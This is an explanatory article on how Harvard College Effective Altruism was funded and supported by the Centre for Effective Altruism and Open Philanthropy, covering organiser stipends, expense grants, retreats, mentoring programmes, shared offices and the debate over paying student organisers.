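# How Harvard College Effective Altruism was funded and supported by the Centre for Effective Altruism and Open Philanthropy

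## The Harvard group and the organisations that paid for it

Harvard College Effective Altruism (HCEA) is a student club at Harvard University. It introduces students to effective altruism, a social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, then try to do it through their careers and donations. The movement developed around 2010. Its main concerns are global poverty, the treatment of animals, and catastrophes that could wipe out humanity, such as engineered pandemics or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that people fail to control.

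University clubs bring many newcomers into effective altruism, and outside organisations have spent heavily on them. At Harvard the main ones were the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports effective altruism groups, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose money comes mostly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy also pays for work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, so its funding may have pushed the club towards that work.

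### A small club with several names

One of HCEA's organisers said in the Harvard Political Review's *The New Social Movement of our Generation* (2015) that the club began in 2012 with occasional meetings to discuss ideas. By the spring of 2015 it was running public talks, reading groups, a blog and a selective fellowship on philanthropy, for which 67 students competed for 24 places. A talk that April by the philosopher Peter Singer drew more than 1,500 sign-ups. The organiser was also promoting the club, but there was enough interest that it booked a second lecture hall for the overflow. Nir Eyal, the faculty adviser at the time, called the enthusiasm "strictly student-driven, without involvement from the Harvard administration". Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism's *Board of Advisors* page lists Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychology professor who studies moral judgement, as the adviser.

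Harvard College Effective Altruism (HCEA) is also called Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism (HUEA), and members and reporters have used Harvard EA and HEA as well. The EA Forum, an online discussion site that CEA runs, has an entry for Harvard Effective Altruism that could mean either the college club or a university-wide one. Anyone searching a list of grants for HCEA has to try all of these names.

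Students mainly join the club through the Arete Fellowship, an introductory discussion course rather than a paid post. According to Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism, five to eight participants and one or two discussion leaders meet for two hours a week over seven weeks. They spend about half of each meeting reading that week's articles and the other half discussing them. Students from any Harvard school can apply. The weekly topics have included global health, animal welfare and longtermism, the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a leading moral priority. Casper, a Harvard organiser, reported that groups at at least seven other colleges in the United States and Canada planned to start their own version in the autumn of 2019.

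For their 2023 article *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* in the student newspaper, the Harvard Crimson, Scott and Wall-Feng asked HCEA's leaders how big the club was. Nikola Jurkovic, then president, guessed that between 20 and 50 students took part in the regular programme, with dozens more in introductory courses and hundreds on the mailing lists. Daniela Shuman, who helped to run the Arete Fellowship, guessed that it had around 40 fellows in the autumn of 2022. HCEA had a board of four and no general meetings. Students who finished the course each got a $10 gift card to pass on to a charity, and joined whichever side group suited them.

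More recently, Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism has advertised weekly dinners, outside speakers, weekend retreats, travel to conferences in the United States and Europe, and a research programme open to students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Retreats and conference travel are expensive for a club with a few dozen regulars, which is largely why outside funders matter to its history.

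### Other groups with Harvard in the name

A grant "for Harvard" may have gone to a group other than HCEA. The law school has HLS Effective Altruism, and graduate students have had Harvard Graduate School of Art & Sciences Effective Altruism. Harvard also had a university-wide group, whose co-president, Trevor Levin, had finished college before most HCEA members arrived. The Boston area had other groups as well.

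The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST), a separate group from HCEA, started in 2022 and later became the AI Safety Student Team. It did not present itself as an effective altruism group, but many HCEA members worked with it, and Scott and Wall-Feng found that it received money from the same national funders. One organiser received an Open Philanthropy grant in 2022 to build up the effective altruism community at Harvard, then left HCEA and spent part of the grant on HAIST with the funder's approval.

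### The funders and the links between them

CEA runs conferences, online courses and the EA Forum, and by late 2023 it supported around 200 university groups. Ben West, then CEA's interim head, put its 2023 budget at $31.4 million, of which $1.26 million, or about 4 per cent, was for university groups. By then CEA had passed most of the job of paying student organisers to Open Philanthropy, so the 2023 share is not a reliable guide to earlier years.

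Throughout this period CEA was part of a larger legal body, Effective Ventures. In *EV's Structure and Charitable Status*, Effective Ventures describes two charities, one British and one American, which sponsor projects and handle their operations. Its *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) still covers CEA as one of the British charity's own projects. In February 2026, CEA's chief executive wrote in the organisation's *Building sustainable momentum* that CEA had not yet left Effective Ventures and hoped to become independent in roughly the first half of the year.

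Effective Ventures itself went by "Centre for Effective Altruism" until 2022, according to a footnote in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025), so an older payment to "CEA" may have been for another Effective Ventures project. Open Philanthropy's list of grants to CEA includes funding for a biosecurity office and for a named scientist's research assistant, which have no obvious connection with student clubs.

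Open Philanthropy is much the larger organisation. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 and directed over $1 billion that year, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its money for student groups came from its team for "capacity building" for global catastrophic risks, which tries to increase the number of people who work on dangers such as pandemics and advanced AI. HCEA's purpose only partly overlaps with the team's. The club wants its members to graduate into careers "aligned with effective altruist principles", in the words of Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism, and those principles could also lead someone to work on malaria or chicken welfare.

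Organisers could apply to a third funder, the EA Infrastructure Fund, which makes grants to projects that build up the movement. It is part of EA Funds, a grantmaking body that CEA founded in 2017. The two organisations split in 2020 and merged again in July 2025.

Much of the money behind all three came from Open Philanthropy. West wrote that a single Open Philanthropy programme had covered 80 per cent of CEA's funding in 2023. The same programme paid student organisers directly. Open Philanthropy lists 22 grants to CEA from 2017 to 2024, totalling about $108 million. Two of them, from 2019 and 2020, have "Community-Building Grants" in their titles, so Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for CEA's grants to groups well before it had its own student programme.

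The Infrastructure Fund was also closely tied to Open Philanthropy, at least for a time. In 2023 EA Funds disclosed that Open Philanthropy had supplied a substantial part of the fund's budget over the past year and all of EA Funds' running costs. The fund's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy, under Claire Zabel, who sat on the board of the British Effective Ventures charity. EA Funds and Open Philanthropy then began to separate. The chair stepped down, and Open Philanthropy replaced its fixed grant with a temporary offer to give two dollars for every dollar from other donors. By 2025 it was paying for EA Funds' operations but not its grants. An Infrastructure Fund grant from 2022 is therefore poor evidence that anyone other than Open Philanthropy thought a group worth backing, though one from 2025 is better evidence.

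None of this means that Open Philanthropy made CEA's decisions. West could not recall Open Philanthropy ever asking CEA to drop an activity because it had too little to do with catastrophic risk. But it had declined to fund some activities for that reason, and in practice CEA did not do them unless it found the money elsewhere.

### What a student group could receive, and how

The most contentious kind of support is the stipend, which pays organisers for their time, whether they are students working a few hours a week or graduates working full time. Funding for group expenses covers the things a club uses. The Centre for Effective Altruism gave snacks, banners and retreats as examples when it explained the system to organisers in December 2024, and its 2025 notice to groups listed snacks, books and room bookings as the most common.

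Mentorship covers advice, regular calls and training, and may involve no payment to the club. Shared space means an office or meeting rooms whose rent a funder covers. If several groups use the same rooms, there is no neat way to say how much of the rent supported each one.

Grants also went to different kinds of recipients. Open Philanthropy's student programme funded individuals, who could ask for money for their own time and for the club's food and supplies in the same application. Other grants, such as CEA's small grants for expenses, went to the club. Some went to an intermediary that spent the money for the students' benefit. For example, Open Philanthropy paid for a HAIST office through CEA, so CEA is named as the recipient and Harvard appears only in the grant's title.

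The group's total funding is easy to miscalculate. A stipend is a student's income and would not appear in the club's accounts. Money that Open Philanthropy gives through the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) can be counted twice, first as a gift from Open Philanthropy and then as support from CEA.

### Who ran university funding, and when

CEA was in charge until 2022. It gave extra help to a set of "focus universities", Harvard among them, and at one stage did so through a branch of its Community Building Grants. (That scheme still exists, but Naomi N (2026), in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants Program*, describes it as serving city and national groups, with money from Coefficient Giving.)

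*CEA is discontinuing its focus university programming* (2022), by the head of the groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), gives the reasons for stopping. The team had tried to serve too many kinds of group at once, and focus-university organisers had rated its services about 85 per cent as valuable as the average service they received. CEA sent organisers who wanted pay to Open Philanthropy, whose new University Organizer Fellowship was open to organisers at any university. The fellowship also covered a broader range of subjects, and Bergal and Zabel, who announced it, said they wanted to fund a much wider set of student groups than CEA's programme had.

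The arrangement lasted about two and a half years. Rose (2024) explained in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* that student groups take a lot of a funder's energy and that CEA, which already mentored the organisers, knew more about them. Effective altruism groups went back to CEA, while AI safety groups stayed with Open Philanthropy until it closed the programme. Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding* page now directs AI safety groups to Kairos, which supports such groups.

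| Period | Effective altruism groups | AI safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2022 | CEA, with extra programmes for focus universities | No separate programme |
| 2022 to December 2024 | Open Philanthropy for pay and expenses; CEA also for expenses | Open Philanthropy |
| January to July 2025 | CEA for new applications | Open Philanthropy |
| From 22 July 2025 | CEA | Kairos |

The table shows changes in who read the applications and made the decisions, but the source of the money changed much less. Open Philanthropy gave CEA $23.2 million in general support in May 2024, a few months before handing the student groups back.

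### Gaps in the record

HCEA does not appear to have published an annual budget, and there is no full public list of the grants it received. Scott and Wall-Feng reported that most of its money came from larger effective altruism organisations such as Open Philanthropy, but they gave no total. Their account is very likely right, given how few other funders appear in any source. When they asked Jurkovic, the club's president, how it used its grants, Jurkovic said that this was not an area of expertise and, after a long pause, that "sometimes we get funding for club activities".

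Open Philanthropy's disclosures do not show how much HCEA received. Open Philanthropy (2024) put the University Organizer Fellowship at about $5.9 million for 2022 to 2024 and named Harvard in a long list of places it had supported, but gave no amount for any of them. Even a figure for Harvard would not isolate HCEA's share, because at least one of the three Harvard students in the autumn 2022 round, Xander Davies, was being paid to build up HAIST. Students also did not necessarily benefit from every announced grant. For example, Open Philanthropy approved a large sum for an effective altruism office in Harvard Square that never opened.

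If HCEA's own accounts became public, they would show what the club spent on books and dinners, but probably not the stipends of the people who ran it or the rent on rooms that somebody else had leased.

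## Paid organisers and money for group expenses

### CEA's grants and the Campus Specialist programme

By June 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was already paying people to organise effective altruism at Harvard through its Community Building Grants, which covered the time of full-time and part-time organisers in cities, countries and universities. That year CEA narrowed the scheme to a short list of places, including 17 focus universities that it chose mainly for their record of producing very influential graduates, such as Nobel laureates, politicians and major philanthropists. Harvard and Stanford already had grants, but MIT, which was also on the list, did not. CEA did not say which group at each university had a grant, so the Harvard grant may have supported Harvard College Effective Altruism (HCEA), the graduate students' group or both.

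In mid-November 2021, according to CEA, Harvard had 1.375 full-time-equivalent staff, where 1 means one person's full-time hours. Of this, 0.925 was for undergraduates, 0.25 for the graduate group and 0.2 for the law school. If full time means 40 hours a week, the undergraduates had 37 hours of organising time, which could be one person's job or four students doing a little over nine hours each. MIT had 1.125 and Stanford 1.3, both close to Harvard's total, while Cambridge in England had 3.5. CEA did not split the MIT and Stanford totals between undergraduates and others, so they can be compared fairly only with Harvard's total. CEA thought each of these universities could use at least two full-time people.

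That autumn CEA replaced the university grants with the more ambitious Campus Specialist programme. A specialist would work for CEA for at least two years and build up a "Campus Centre" with an office and a full-time team. Starting pay in the United States, for someone with no work experience, was $66,900 to $80,000. Students could take paid part-time internships alongside their degrees. When it launched the programme, CEA apologised for faults in the old grants. They had lasted only a year at a time, and some organisers had felt they could lose their income and their career if they fell short of standards they could not see. Others had part-time funding and needed a second job.

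These are high salaries for running a student club, and CEA defended them with a rough calculation. It assumed that a good specialist could help steer ten people a year into unusually valuable careers, each worth an extra $2 million a year for 40 years. Discounting future value at 20 per cent a year, it put the total at about $80 million, before allowing for people who would have taken such careers anyway. The $2 million figure is little more than a guess, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the total would still be well above a salary. This helps explain why the funders worried more about finding good organisers than about what they cost. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy told CEA that, from a longtermist point of view, strong organisers should generally do this work rather than take a job that let them donate more than $500,000 a year.

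The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave up the programme in 2022. It was stretched across too many kinds of group, and it found that the programme's central service, weekly management calls with organisers on distant campuses, helped less than it had hoped. Demand for basic help at focus universities had more than tripled in a year, so new staff were kept busy with applications and calls and had little time to try anything else. Hiring for a Campus Centre took six months. CEA also worried that other organisations were staying out of the field because CEA already seemed to be covering it. It said it still thought the work was valuable, and Open Philanthropy's willingness to keep paying for organisers supports that view.

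### The University Organizer Fellowship

Open Philanthropy's replacement, the University Organizer Fellowship, was a grant rather than a job. Students and non-students could apply for part-time or full-time work. Applicants did not need experience, but they had to commit to at least ten hours over a semester, and they could not claim for past work. Open Philanthropy usually paid the stipend as a lump sum, based partly on the hours an organiser expected to work. Most recipients worked 15 hours a week or less. Recipients could spend up to a tenth of their paid time learning, for example by reading machine learning papers if their group was about AI.

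When choosing organisers to fund, Bergal and Zabel looked for people who were open-minded and "truth-seeking", who understood their group's subject or knew the limits of their understanding, and who cared about the group. Organisers also had to be sociable enough not to put people off, which Bergal described as a much lower bar than being outgoing. Bergal was wary of ambitious organisers with a weak grasp of the ideas, because they could misrepresent those ideas to many people. By August 2022 Open Philanthropy had directly evaluated 78 organisers and offered funding to 47 of them, or 60 per cent.

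Zabel made the case for paying organisers. In Open Philanthropy's research, people working on the projects it valued most gave effective altruism groups 6 to 7 per cent of the credit they assigned to all the movement's sources of influence. Student groups received two-thirds to three-quarters of that, or roughly 4 to 5 per cent of the total. This share was modest, but Open Philanthropy valued these people's work very highly. Zabel was confident that raising an organiser's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worthwhile if it made a group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than middling. Nobody knew whether it would, and Zabel called the higher pay an experiment worth trying for a few years. Zabel also acknowledged that generous pay might attract people who did not share the funder's goals.

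Open Philanthropy at first offered American undergraduates $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time work, with part-time pay in proportion. That is about $22 to $38 an hour for a 40-hour week, 52 weeks a year. By December 2024 the usual range was $21 to $27 an hour, so the top rate had fallen by about 30%.

An undergraduate who worked ten hours a week for a 30-week academic year would earn $6,300 at $21 an hour and $8,100 at $27. Under the older scale, the same 300 hours would have earned about $6,500 to $11,500. These are examples of what the terms allowed, and no public source gives an hourly rate for anyone at HCEA.

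### Which Harvard organisers received money

The best-documented grant came in February 2022, a few months before Bergal and Zabel publicly described the fellowship. Open Philanthropy recommended $75,000 for Fiona Pollack, a Harvard undergraduate, to organise the university's effective altruism community. Pollack, who also co-founded HAIST that year, later told Scott and Wall-Feng that about $14,000 had gone on HAIST's expenses, with Open Philanthropy's approval. Of this, $7,200 paid for software such as Airtable and Squarespace, and most of the rest paid for accommodation at a workshop in Virginia that HAIST held with MIT's AI safety group.

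A little under a fifth of the $75,000 grant for effective altruism organising went to HAIST, a separate AI safety club. Pollack had stopped organising for HCEA by the spring of 2023, and there is no public breakdown of the other $61,000 or so, so the full grant can't be attributed to either group.

Three Harvard students were among the 116 people in the fellowship's autumn 2022 round, which totalled $3.1 million. The average of about $27,000 each is a poor guide to what any of the three received, because the programme funded both full-time staff and students working a few hours a week. Xander Davies, HAIST's other co-founder, received a stipend for his work on that group. He was unsure whether the terms allowed him to disclose the amount, but thought of it as "an hourly wage", having quit other jobs to build up the team.

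One of the three stipends was for HAIST. Another went to Nick Gabrieli, who was leading an Arete discussion group for HCEA when Scott and Wall-Feng visited. His stipend was therefore probably for HCEA, but he declined an interview and nothing confirms it. Scott and Wall-Feng did not name the third student, whose stipend could have been for HCEA, HAIST or neither.

### Food, retreats and Essex Woods

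Open Philanthropy's grants for group expenses were commonly between $2,000 and $40,000 a year. They were not tied to particular items, so an organiser could choose, for example, to spend more on a good venue and less on food.

In 2022, part of an Open Philanthropy grant paid for a weekend at Essex Woods, a secluded venue about an hour north of Harvard that charged around $5,000 a night. The guests were HCEA's Arete fellows and members of the university-wide group, so the money was not spent on HCEA alone. Scott and Wall-Feng describe workshops, games, dinner and a hot tub, and compare the cost with what the same money could do through a malaria charity. The Arete course teaches students to make this kind of comparison.

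The organisers also saw that the spending might be a problem. Afterwards, they asked on their feedback form how uncomfortable it had made people feel, but Scott and Wall-Feng do not report the answers.

Trevor Levin, of the university-wide group, defended the spending by comparing it to what companies spend on recruitment. Levin argued that some problems, AI safety being an extreme case, are short of people rather than money, so funders have to find ways to use money to bring people in. Levin then qualified this, worried that it sounded like looking for ways to use up spare cash, and said the real claim was that a retreat can greatly speed up people's adoption of the movement's ideas, by as much as 100 times according to one of Levin's forum posts. Levin guessed that several people had joined because of a retreat, and said the group would have paid for that result.

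The recruitment argument is reasonable, since most effective altruists would think $10,000 for a weekend cheap if it led even one capable person to spend a career on a neglected problem. But Levin was guessing about the people who joined, and some of them would have joined anyway, because students who give up a weekend for a retreat are already more interested than most. A cheaper venue might have worked as well, and the comparison with company recruitment does not settle that. Jōsh Mysoré, who had taken the Arete course, asked "What is effective about that?" when discussing the club's spending on space, food and socials.

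### Why Open Philanthropy stopped paying undergraduates

Open Philanthropy stopped taking new applications for undergraduate stipends after 31 December 2024. This applied to all student groups, including AI safety groups. Rose announced the change alongside the separate decision to hand effective altruism groups back to CEA. Graduate students at groups outside effective altruism could still apply, because Open Philanthropy considered it less unusual to pay them and their time generally worth more.

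Rose's evidence came from surveys of organisers whom Open Philanthropy had funded. On average, they reported that stipends made them more motivated and effective and led them to work more hours. Some could not have organised without the money. Rose called the effect substantive but "not enormous". The organisers also reported that other students often had a mildly or moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves avoided mentioning the stipends for fear of how it would look. Because recipients have a reason to say that stipends help, their reports of drawbacks are more persuasive than their reports of benefits. Rose did not publish the number of respondents or the size of the effects.

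Rose also noted that student groups in other fields rarely pay undergraduates for part-time organising, and thought that organisers already introducing unfamiliar ideas should not also have to defend a wage. Rose considered the decision difficult, and still thought food, retreats and sometimes offices were worth paying for, even where they were unusual.

Zabel had considered the same risk in 2022 and reached the opposite conclusion. Zabel accepted that paying organisers might look frivolous, but wrote that Open Philanthropy generally preferred explaining its unconventional choices to giving up good ones "out of fear of social censure". Two years of reports from campuses seem to have changed the funder's mind about how well this approach worked for students.

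Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that maintains the forum LessWrong, objected strongly in the comments. If stipends are good value, Habryka argued, then dropping them to look frugal wastes money, because the funder must spend more elsewhere to get the same result. It also leaves organisers with something awkward to explain. They used to be able to say that the club paid people because it was cost-effective. Now they would have to say that the club's own principles favour paying them, but that the funder gave in because outsiders found it odd. Habryka thought that people respect consistency, and that managing appearances in this way would cost the movement more respect in the long run. (Another commenter pointed out that Lightcone and the foundation behind Open Philanthropy were on bad terms, which may account for some of the heat.)

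Zach Stein-Perlman replied that this was circular. He said Open Philanthropy had not betrayed any principle, because it had weighed the damage to groups' reputations and concluded that stipends were not worth it overall. Habryka answered that the damage existed only because students did not yet understand cost-effectiveness, which the club exists to teach them. He said it was a bad way to begin a relationship with them.

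Another commenter, David T, questioned whether stipends were good value. The survey showed that paid organisers did more, but not that they did enough more to justify the cost. An organiser's main job is to attract people to an altruistic cause, and being paid well for work that organisers of other clubs do for free could make that harder. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy's staff had in the past rated university groups well above most of their other grants. That does not answer David T's objection, because student groups could give a good return overall without the stipends being responsible for it. The complaint about candour is also weaker than it looks, since Rose gave the reason openly and any organiser can repeat it.

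A different objection concerned students who need to earn money. In a comment on the Centre for Effective Altruism's announcement of the change, an organiser with an Open Philanthropy grant wrote that the grant had been the most important thing in getting a new group started. The organiser feared that, without pay, running groups would be left to well-off students. Another commenter suspected that few applicants were in real hardship. The reply was that hardship is the wrong test because ordinary students take jobs, as 43 per cent of full-time students in the United States did in the surveys cited. Davies, who had quit other jobs to work on HAIST, is a Harvard example.

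Jason, who commented on both announcements, suggested that funders keep stipends for students with financial need, judged by something like their eligibility for financial aid, and pay no more than the usual campus wage. This would deal with much of the embarrassment and the unfairness, and neither funder explained why it would not work. CEA's Joris Pijpers agreed that some organisers probably depended on the money. He said the question was how many, and that CEA would look into it in the new year.

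Open Philanthropy closed what remained of the fellowship in July 2025 and said that organisers had benefited from more active support than it was well placed to give.

### What an HCEA organiser can apply for now

CEA does not appear to have brought back regular pay for student organisers. In December 2024 it said it lacked the capacity to set up part-time stipends but was exploring the idea and hoped to publish more by the following summer. It did take over paying two full-time university organisers, whose universities it did not name. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, a page about its mentoring scheme for organisers, says there is no stipend for the autumn 2026 round, but invites anyone who could not apply without one to get in touch.

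A few organisers on the mentoring scheme may have been exceptions and had some money, since the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Important announcement for groups*, from May 2025, included "OSP stipends (if applicable)" among the payments that the Centre was about to pause for two months. The same notice confirms that Community Building Grants were open only for renewals. The EA Infrastructure Fund is not an obvious alternative either, since the Centre's guide to funding options (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2025) listed it as a source of pay for people who run groups outside universities.

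HCEA can apply for a Group Support Grant to cover expenses. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Group Support Grants* page sets no maximum, but the default is $400 to $1,500 a year for smaller groups, $1,500 to $4,500 for medium ones and $4,500 to $9,000 for larger ones. The top default amount of $9,000 is less than a quarter of the $40,000 that Open Philanthropy's expense grants could reach, and not much more than the $8,100 that one undergraduate could have earned for ten hours a week under the old fellowship.

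CEA has guidelines for individual items too. It sets them for San Francisco prices and asks groups elsewhere to adjust.

| Expense | Usual limit |
|---|---|
| Snacks and drinks | $6 a person per event |
| Meals | $20 a person, for one or two meals a semester |
| Banners and posters for club fairs | About $300 |
| Venue hire | About $200 an event |
| Two-night retreat | $150 a person, at most one a semester |

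Essex Woods would be hard to fit within this limit. Two nights at $5,000 a night would need 67 guests to keep the cost to $150 each, not counting food. The weekly dinners that HCEA advertises also go beyond what CEA covers by default, so the club must get an exception, keep the food very simple or find the money elsewhere. Groups can ask to exceed the guidelines if they give a reason, but CEA is more reluctant to approve retreats than ordinary meetings. It does not pay for shared offices. Members who want to travel to CEA's conferences have to apply for support individually.

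Before CEA will consider a group's budget, one of its active organisers has to pass a 20- to 25-minute interview about effective altruism and how to run a group. About three-quarters of active lead organisers pass, and anyone who fails can try again after six months. The process takes up to seven weeks. A group that receives a grant has to report on its spending halfway through and at the end, and keep receipts for anything over $500. Groups devoted to a single cause, such as HAIST, are not eligible, but HCEA could use a grant to run an AI safety course.

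## Mentorship, offices and programmes shared with MIT and Stanford

CEA also gave Harvard's organisers advice and training, which until 2022 came from its team for focus universities. Organisers could book calls with the team and attend retreats in the United States or Britain. CEA reported that in roughly the second half of 2021 the team answered 200 requests for calls and hosted 125 people at its retreats. It estimated that at least ten part-time organisers at top universities would not have taken on the role without its help. These figures cover all the focus universities, and CEA did not report Harvard's separately.

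### How organisers rated CEA's help in 2022

In January 2022 CEA asked some full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate how useful they had found various kinds of support, on a scale from 1 to 7. The 13 kinds provided by CEA averaged 4.2. The eight from other sources, such as Lightcone's winter retreat, calls with grantmakers, and the Global Challenges Project, which ran programmes for student organisers, averaged 5.1. CEA put similar questions to people who had attended its summit for group organisers that month, many of them from younger groups. Their average ratings were higher, but CEA's support still scored lower than the rest, at 4.8 compared with 5.4.

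CEA did not give the number of respondents, but it can be roughly estimated from the totals it published. In the first survey, CEA's services scored 246 points at an average of 4.2, which means about 59 ratings, or four or five per service, so a couple of unhappy organisers could have changed the result. CEA also pointed out that it had divided its own work into finer categories than other people's, which may have lowered its average, and that some of its retreats were for less involved organisers than those it surveyed.

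Still, CEA had no obvious reason to make itself look bad, and the two surveys had consistent results. The details are also believable. Organisers found calls with CEA's staff less useful than calls with outsiders, and found retreats more useful. The summit group seemed to get more from long or single-project events than from CEA's short retreats.

None of this is direct evidence about Harvard, because the first survey left out Harvard's organisers and CEA did not say which universities the summit group came from.

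### The Organizer Support Program

After giving up the focus-university programme, CEA kept mentoring organisers in a cheaper form. Its Organizer Support Program, which began as a small trial in spring 2022, gives people who run existing groups a mentor, training and written guides. The mentoring helps them prepare for the start of a semester. It can end after three weeks, but many organisers keep their mentor for the whole semester.

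In a review of its summer 2023 work, CEA named Harvard and Stanford among the universities with organisers on the programme that autumn. The programme had 68 participants from 52 groups, so Harvard was getting a standard service. CEA did not name the Harvard group. It was probably HCEA, but CEA had just started to admit a few AI safety groups, so the organiser could have come from HAIST.

Of the 70 people in the spring 2023 round, 34 said how likely they were to recommend the programme, and their answers averaged 7.3 out of 10. CEA then matched organisers with mentors more carefully. The autumn participants rated the programme 8.8, up from 8.0 in a survey during the spring round, but the autumn survey took place earlier in the semester, when people may have been more enthusiastic.

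CEA reserved some extra support for highly ranked universities. In May 2023, before its London conference, it held a summit mostly for experienced organisers from established groups. Attendees gave it a lukewarm 7.7 out of 10 for whether they would recommend it, but the median attendee considered it 3.5 times as good a use of time as what they would have done instead. CEA did not say whether anyone from Harvard attended.

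### The 2024 pilot

In July 2024 CEA began a more intensive version of the programme at ten universities: Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Yale, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* (Joris, McCurdy and Dial, 2024) describes it. Fifteen organisers took part, each with a mentor from CEA or elsewhere in the movement. They started in July instead of late August so they could plan before students arrived. In August they planned the semester at a retreat in Boston, and CEA scheduled a workshop for November on how to keep students involved after the introductory course.

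The Harvard group was very probably HCEA, because the pilot was for "principles-first" groups. CEA uses that term for groups that teach effective altruism's general ideas without committing to one cause.

Joris Pijpers, who ran the team, estimated that it had spent about 20 per cent of its time since May on the pilot and at least 30 per cent on programmes open to groups everywhere. If everyone on the team except its one part-time student worked full time, the pilot took roughly half a day of staff time a week for each group in it. Pijpers was uneasy about favouring famous universities, and wrote that most of the talented people the movement wants are elsewhere. But Pijpers thought some extra effort at those universities was justified now that help for everyone else was in place, especially if other groups could copy what worked.

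By the 2026–27 academic year, CEA wanted each group to have at least 50 students finishing the introductory course, 15 to 20 members going to conferences, and eight or more newly committed people taking "significant actions" because of the movement's ideas. Its staff called these working targets and did not want organisers to chase the numbers for their own sake.

Organisers gave the Boston retreat 9.6 out of 10, and their average motivation to build their groups rose from 7.2 to 8.4. People often leave a retreat in high spirits, so later activity on campus is a better test. After the autumn semester, CEA reported that applications to introductory courses had averaged 32 per group, up from 14 the year before.

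It's hard to know how much of this large rise the pilot caused. CEA reported no comparison with similar groups outside the pilot, and its figures for the previous year were incomplete. Two groups had received no applications in 2023. If they reached the new average, and CEA counted all ten groups in both years, those two accounted for more than a third of the increase. Autumn 2023 may also have been a poor baseline, because it was the first autumn after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of the best-known effective altruists.

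CEA anonymised the groups on its chart, so it gives no figure for Harvard. HCEA may have had less room to grow than most groups. Daniela Shuman guessed that it had around 40 Arete fellows in the autumn of 2022, two years before the pilot, which was more than the pilot's average for applications. Two semesters like that would have put HCEA well above 50 students a year, if most of them finished the course.

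CEA has since put Kennan McClung in charge of the programme. McClung previously expanded the university programme of One for the World, a charity that asks students to pledge donations, according to CEA's staff profile *Kennan McClung*.

### Help from Stanford

Joris and colleagues wanted the pilot groups to match Stanford's effective altruism group as it was in 2020. By then or soon after, Stanford's organisers were helping other universities. In its January 2022 surveys, CEA counted their "residencies" as outside help but did not explain how they worked. In 2023, CEA's own interns arranged residencies in which experienced organisers visited another university at the start of a semester, either to help its effective altruism or AI safety group get started or to learn from it.

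HCEA's organisers may have taken part in the Stanford residencies, since Harvard was a focus university and the summit attendees who rated the residencies came from focus universities. But CEA did not name the participants, and no account of the residencies mentions anyone from HCEA attending.

Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who took a master's degree at Stanford in 2020, is the clearest link between Stanford and Harvard. Stanford EA credits Jeyapragasan and other members with founding the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which works on threats to humanity's survival. They also helped to start MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and a set of online introductory courses in effective altruism. Jeyapragasan then set up AI safety programmes at MIT and Harvard.

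When CEA closed its focus-university programme in 2022, it thanked a team member called Kuhan. This was almost certainly the Kuhan who later introduced a new organisation, with Trevor and other colleagues, in *Announcing the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. The organisation supports AI safety research and outreach around Boston and works with HAIST and its MIT counterpart. Kuhan and Trevor founded it with Alexandra and Xander. Xander is evidently Xander Davies of HAIST, and Trevor is evidently Trevor Levin of Harvard's university-wide effective altruism group.

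Stanford's experience reached Harvard, but the documented part went to AI safety groups. HCEA may have learned a good deal informally, because it shared members with HAIST and Levin was nearby.

### Programmes shared with MIT

MIT is about 15 minutes from Harvard by subway, and effective altruists at the two universities have mixed regularly. In 2023 HCEA held a social every Saturday in a house near campus where its president, Nikola Jurkovic, lived with four friends. Scott and Wall-Feng found that every other social was open to students from other Boston-area universities. More recently, Harvard Undergraduate Effective Altruism has advertised Sunday evening socials for people from Harvard and MIT, with regulars from around ten universities. At some point the groups also shared a sign-up form, *Get Involved with MIT, Harvard, or Boston EA*, where newcomers could say what they wanted to talk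 about and with whom.

The most substantial shared programme is the Impact Research Initiative, which HCEA advertises to students at both universities. Small teams work with an experienced mentor for eight weeks to research a question in AI governance, technical AI safety, biosecurity, global health or animal welfare. The best project wins $1,500. HCEA does not say who funds the prize or whether the mentors are paid.

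### An office for the Harvard AI Safety Team

Open Philanthropy also paid for rooms. It recommended two office grants to CEA in August 2022, and the smaller was for HAIST. Open Philanthropy describes it as $250,000 to rent and refurbish a temporary office for one year. (The date comes from Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard AI Safety Office*, an entry in a database that copies grant records.)

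This office did open, and Davies told Scott and Wall-Feng that it was "pretty research-y" and a little like a start-up, with people often at whiteboards working on problems. In a forum post that December, he wrote that making the office fun and convenient had improved the group's programmes and social events and strengthened its sense of community. This is a founder's opinion of his own office, but a new student group plausibly does better with somewhere to meet.

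HAIST still needed office space, and Open Philanthropy later paid for some through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. HCEA members who worked with HAIST presumably used its office, but the money was for HAIST's work.

### The Harvard Square coworking space

The other office was a far bigger project. Ahmid and Michel (2022) announced in May 2022, in *Do you want to work in the new Boston EA office at Harvard Square?*, that Effective Ventures, CEA's parent body, would open a space in Harvard Square in the first half of 2023. It would have room for about 40 professionals at a time. Students from Harvard and other local universities would have a separate area for working, meetings and events, alongside offices for full-time outreach staff. The site was less than five minutes' walk from most of Harvard's undergraduate residences, and the hope was that able students would get to know people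 already working on the movement's causes.

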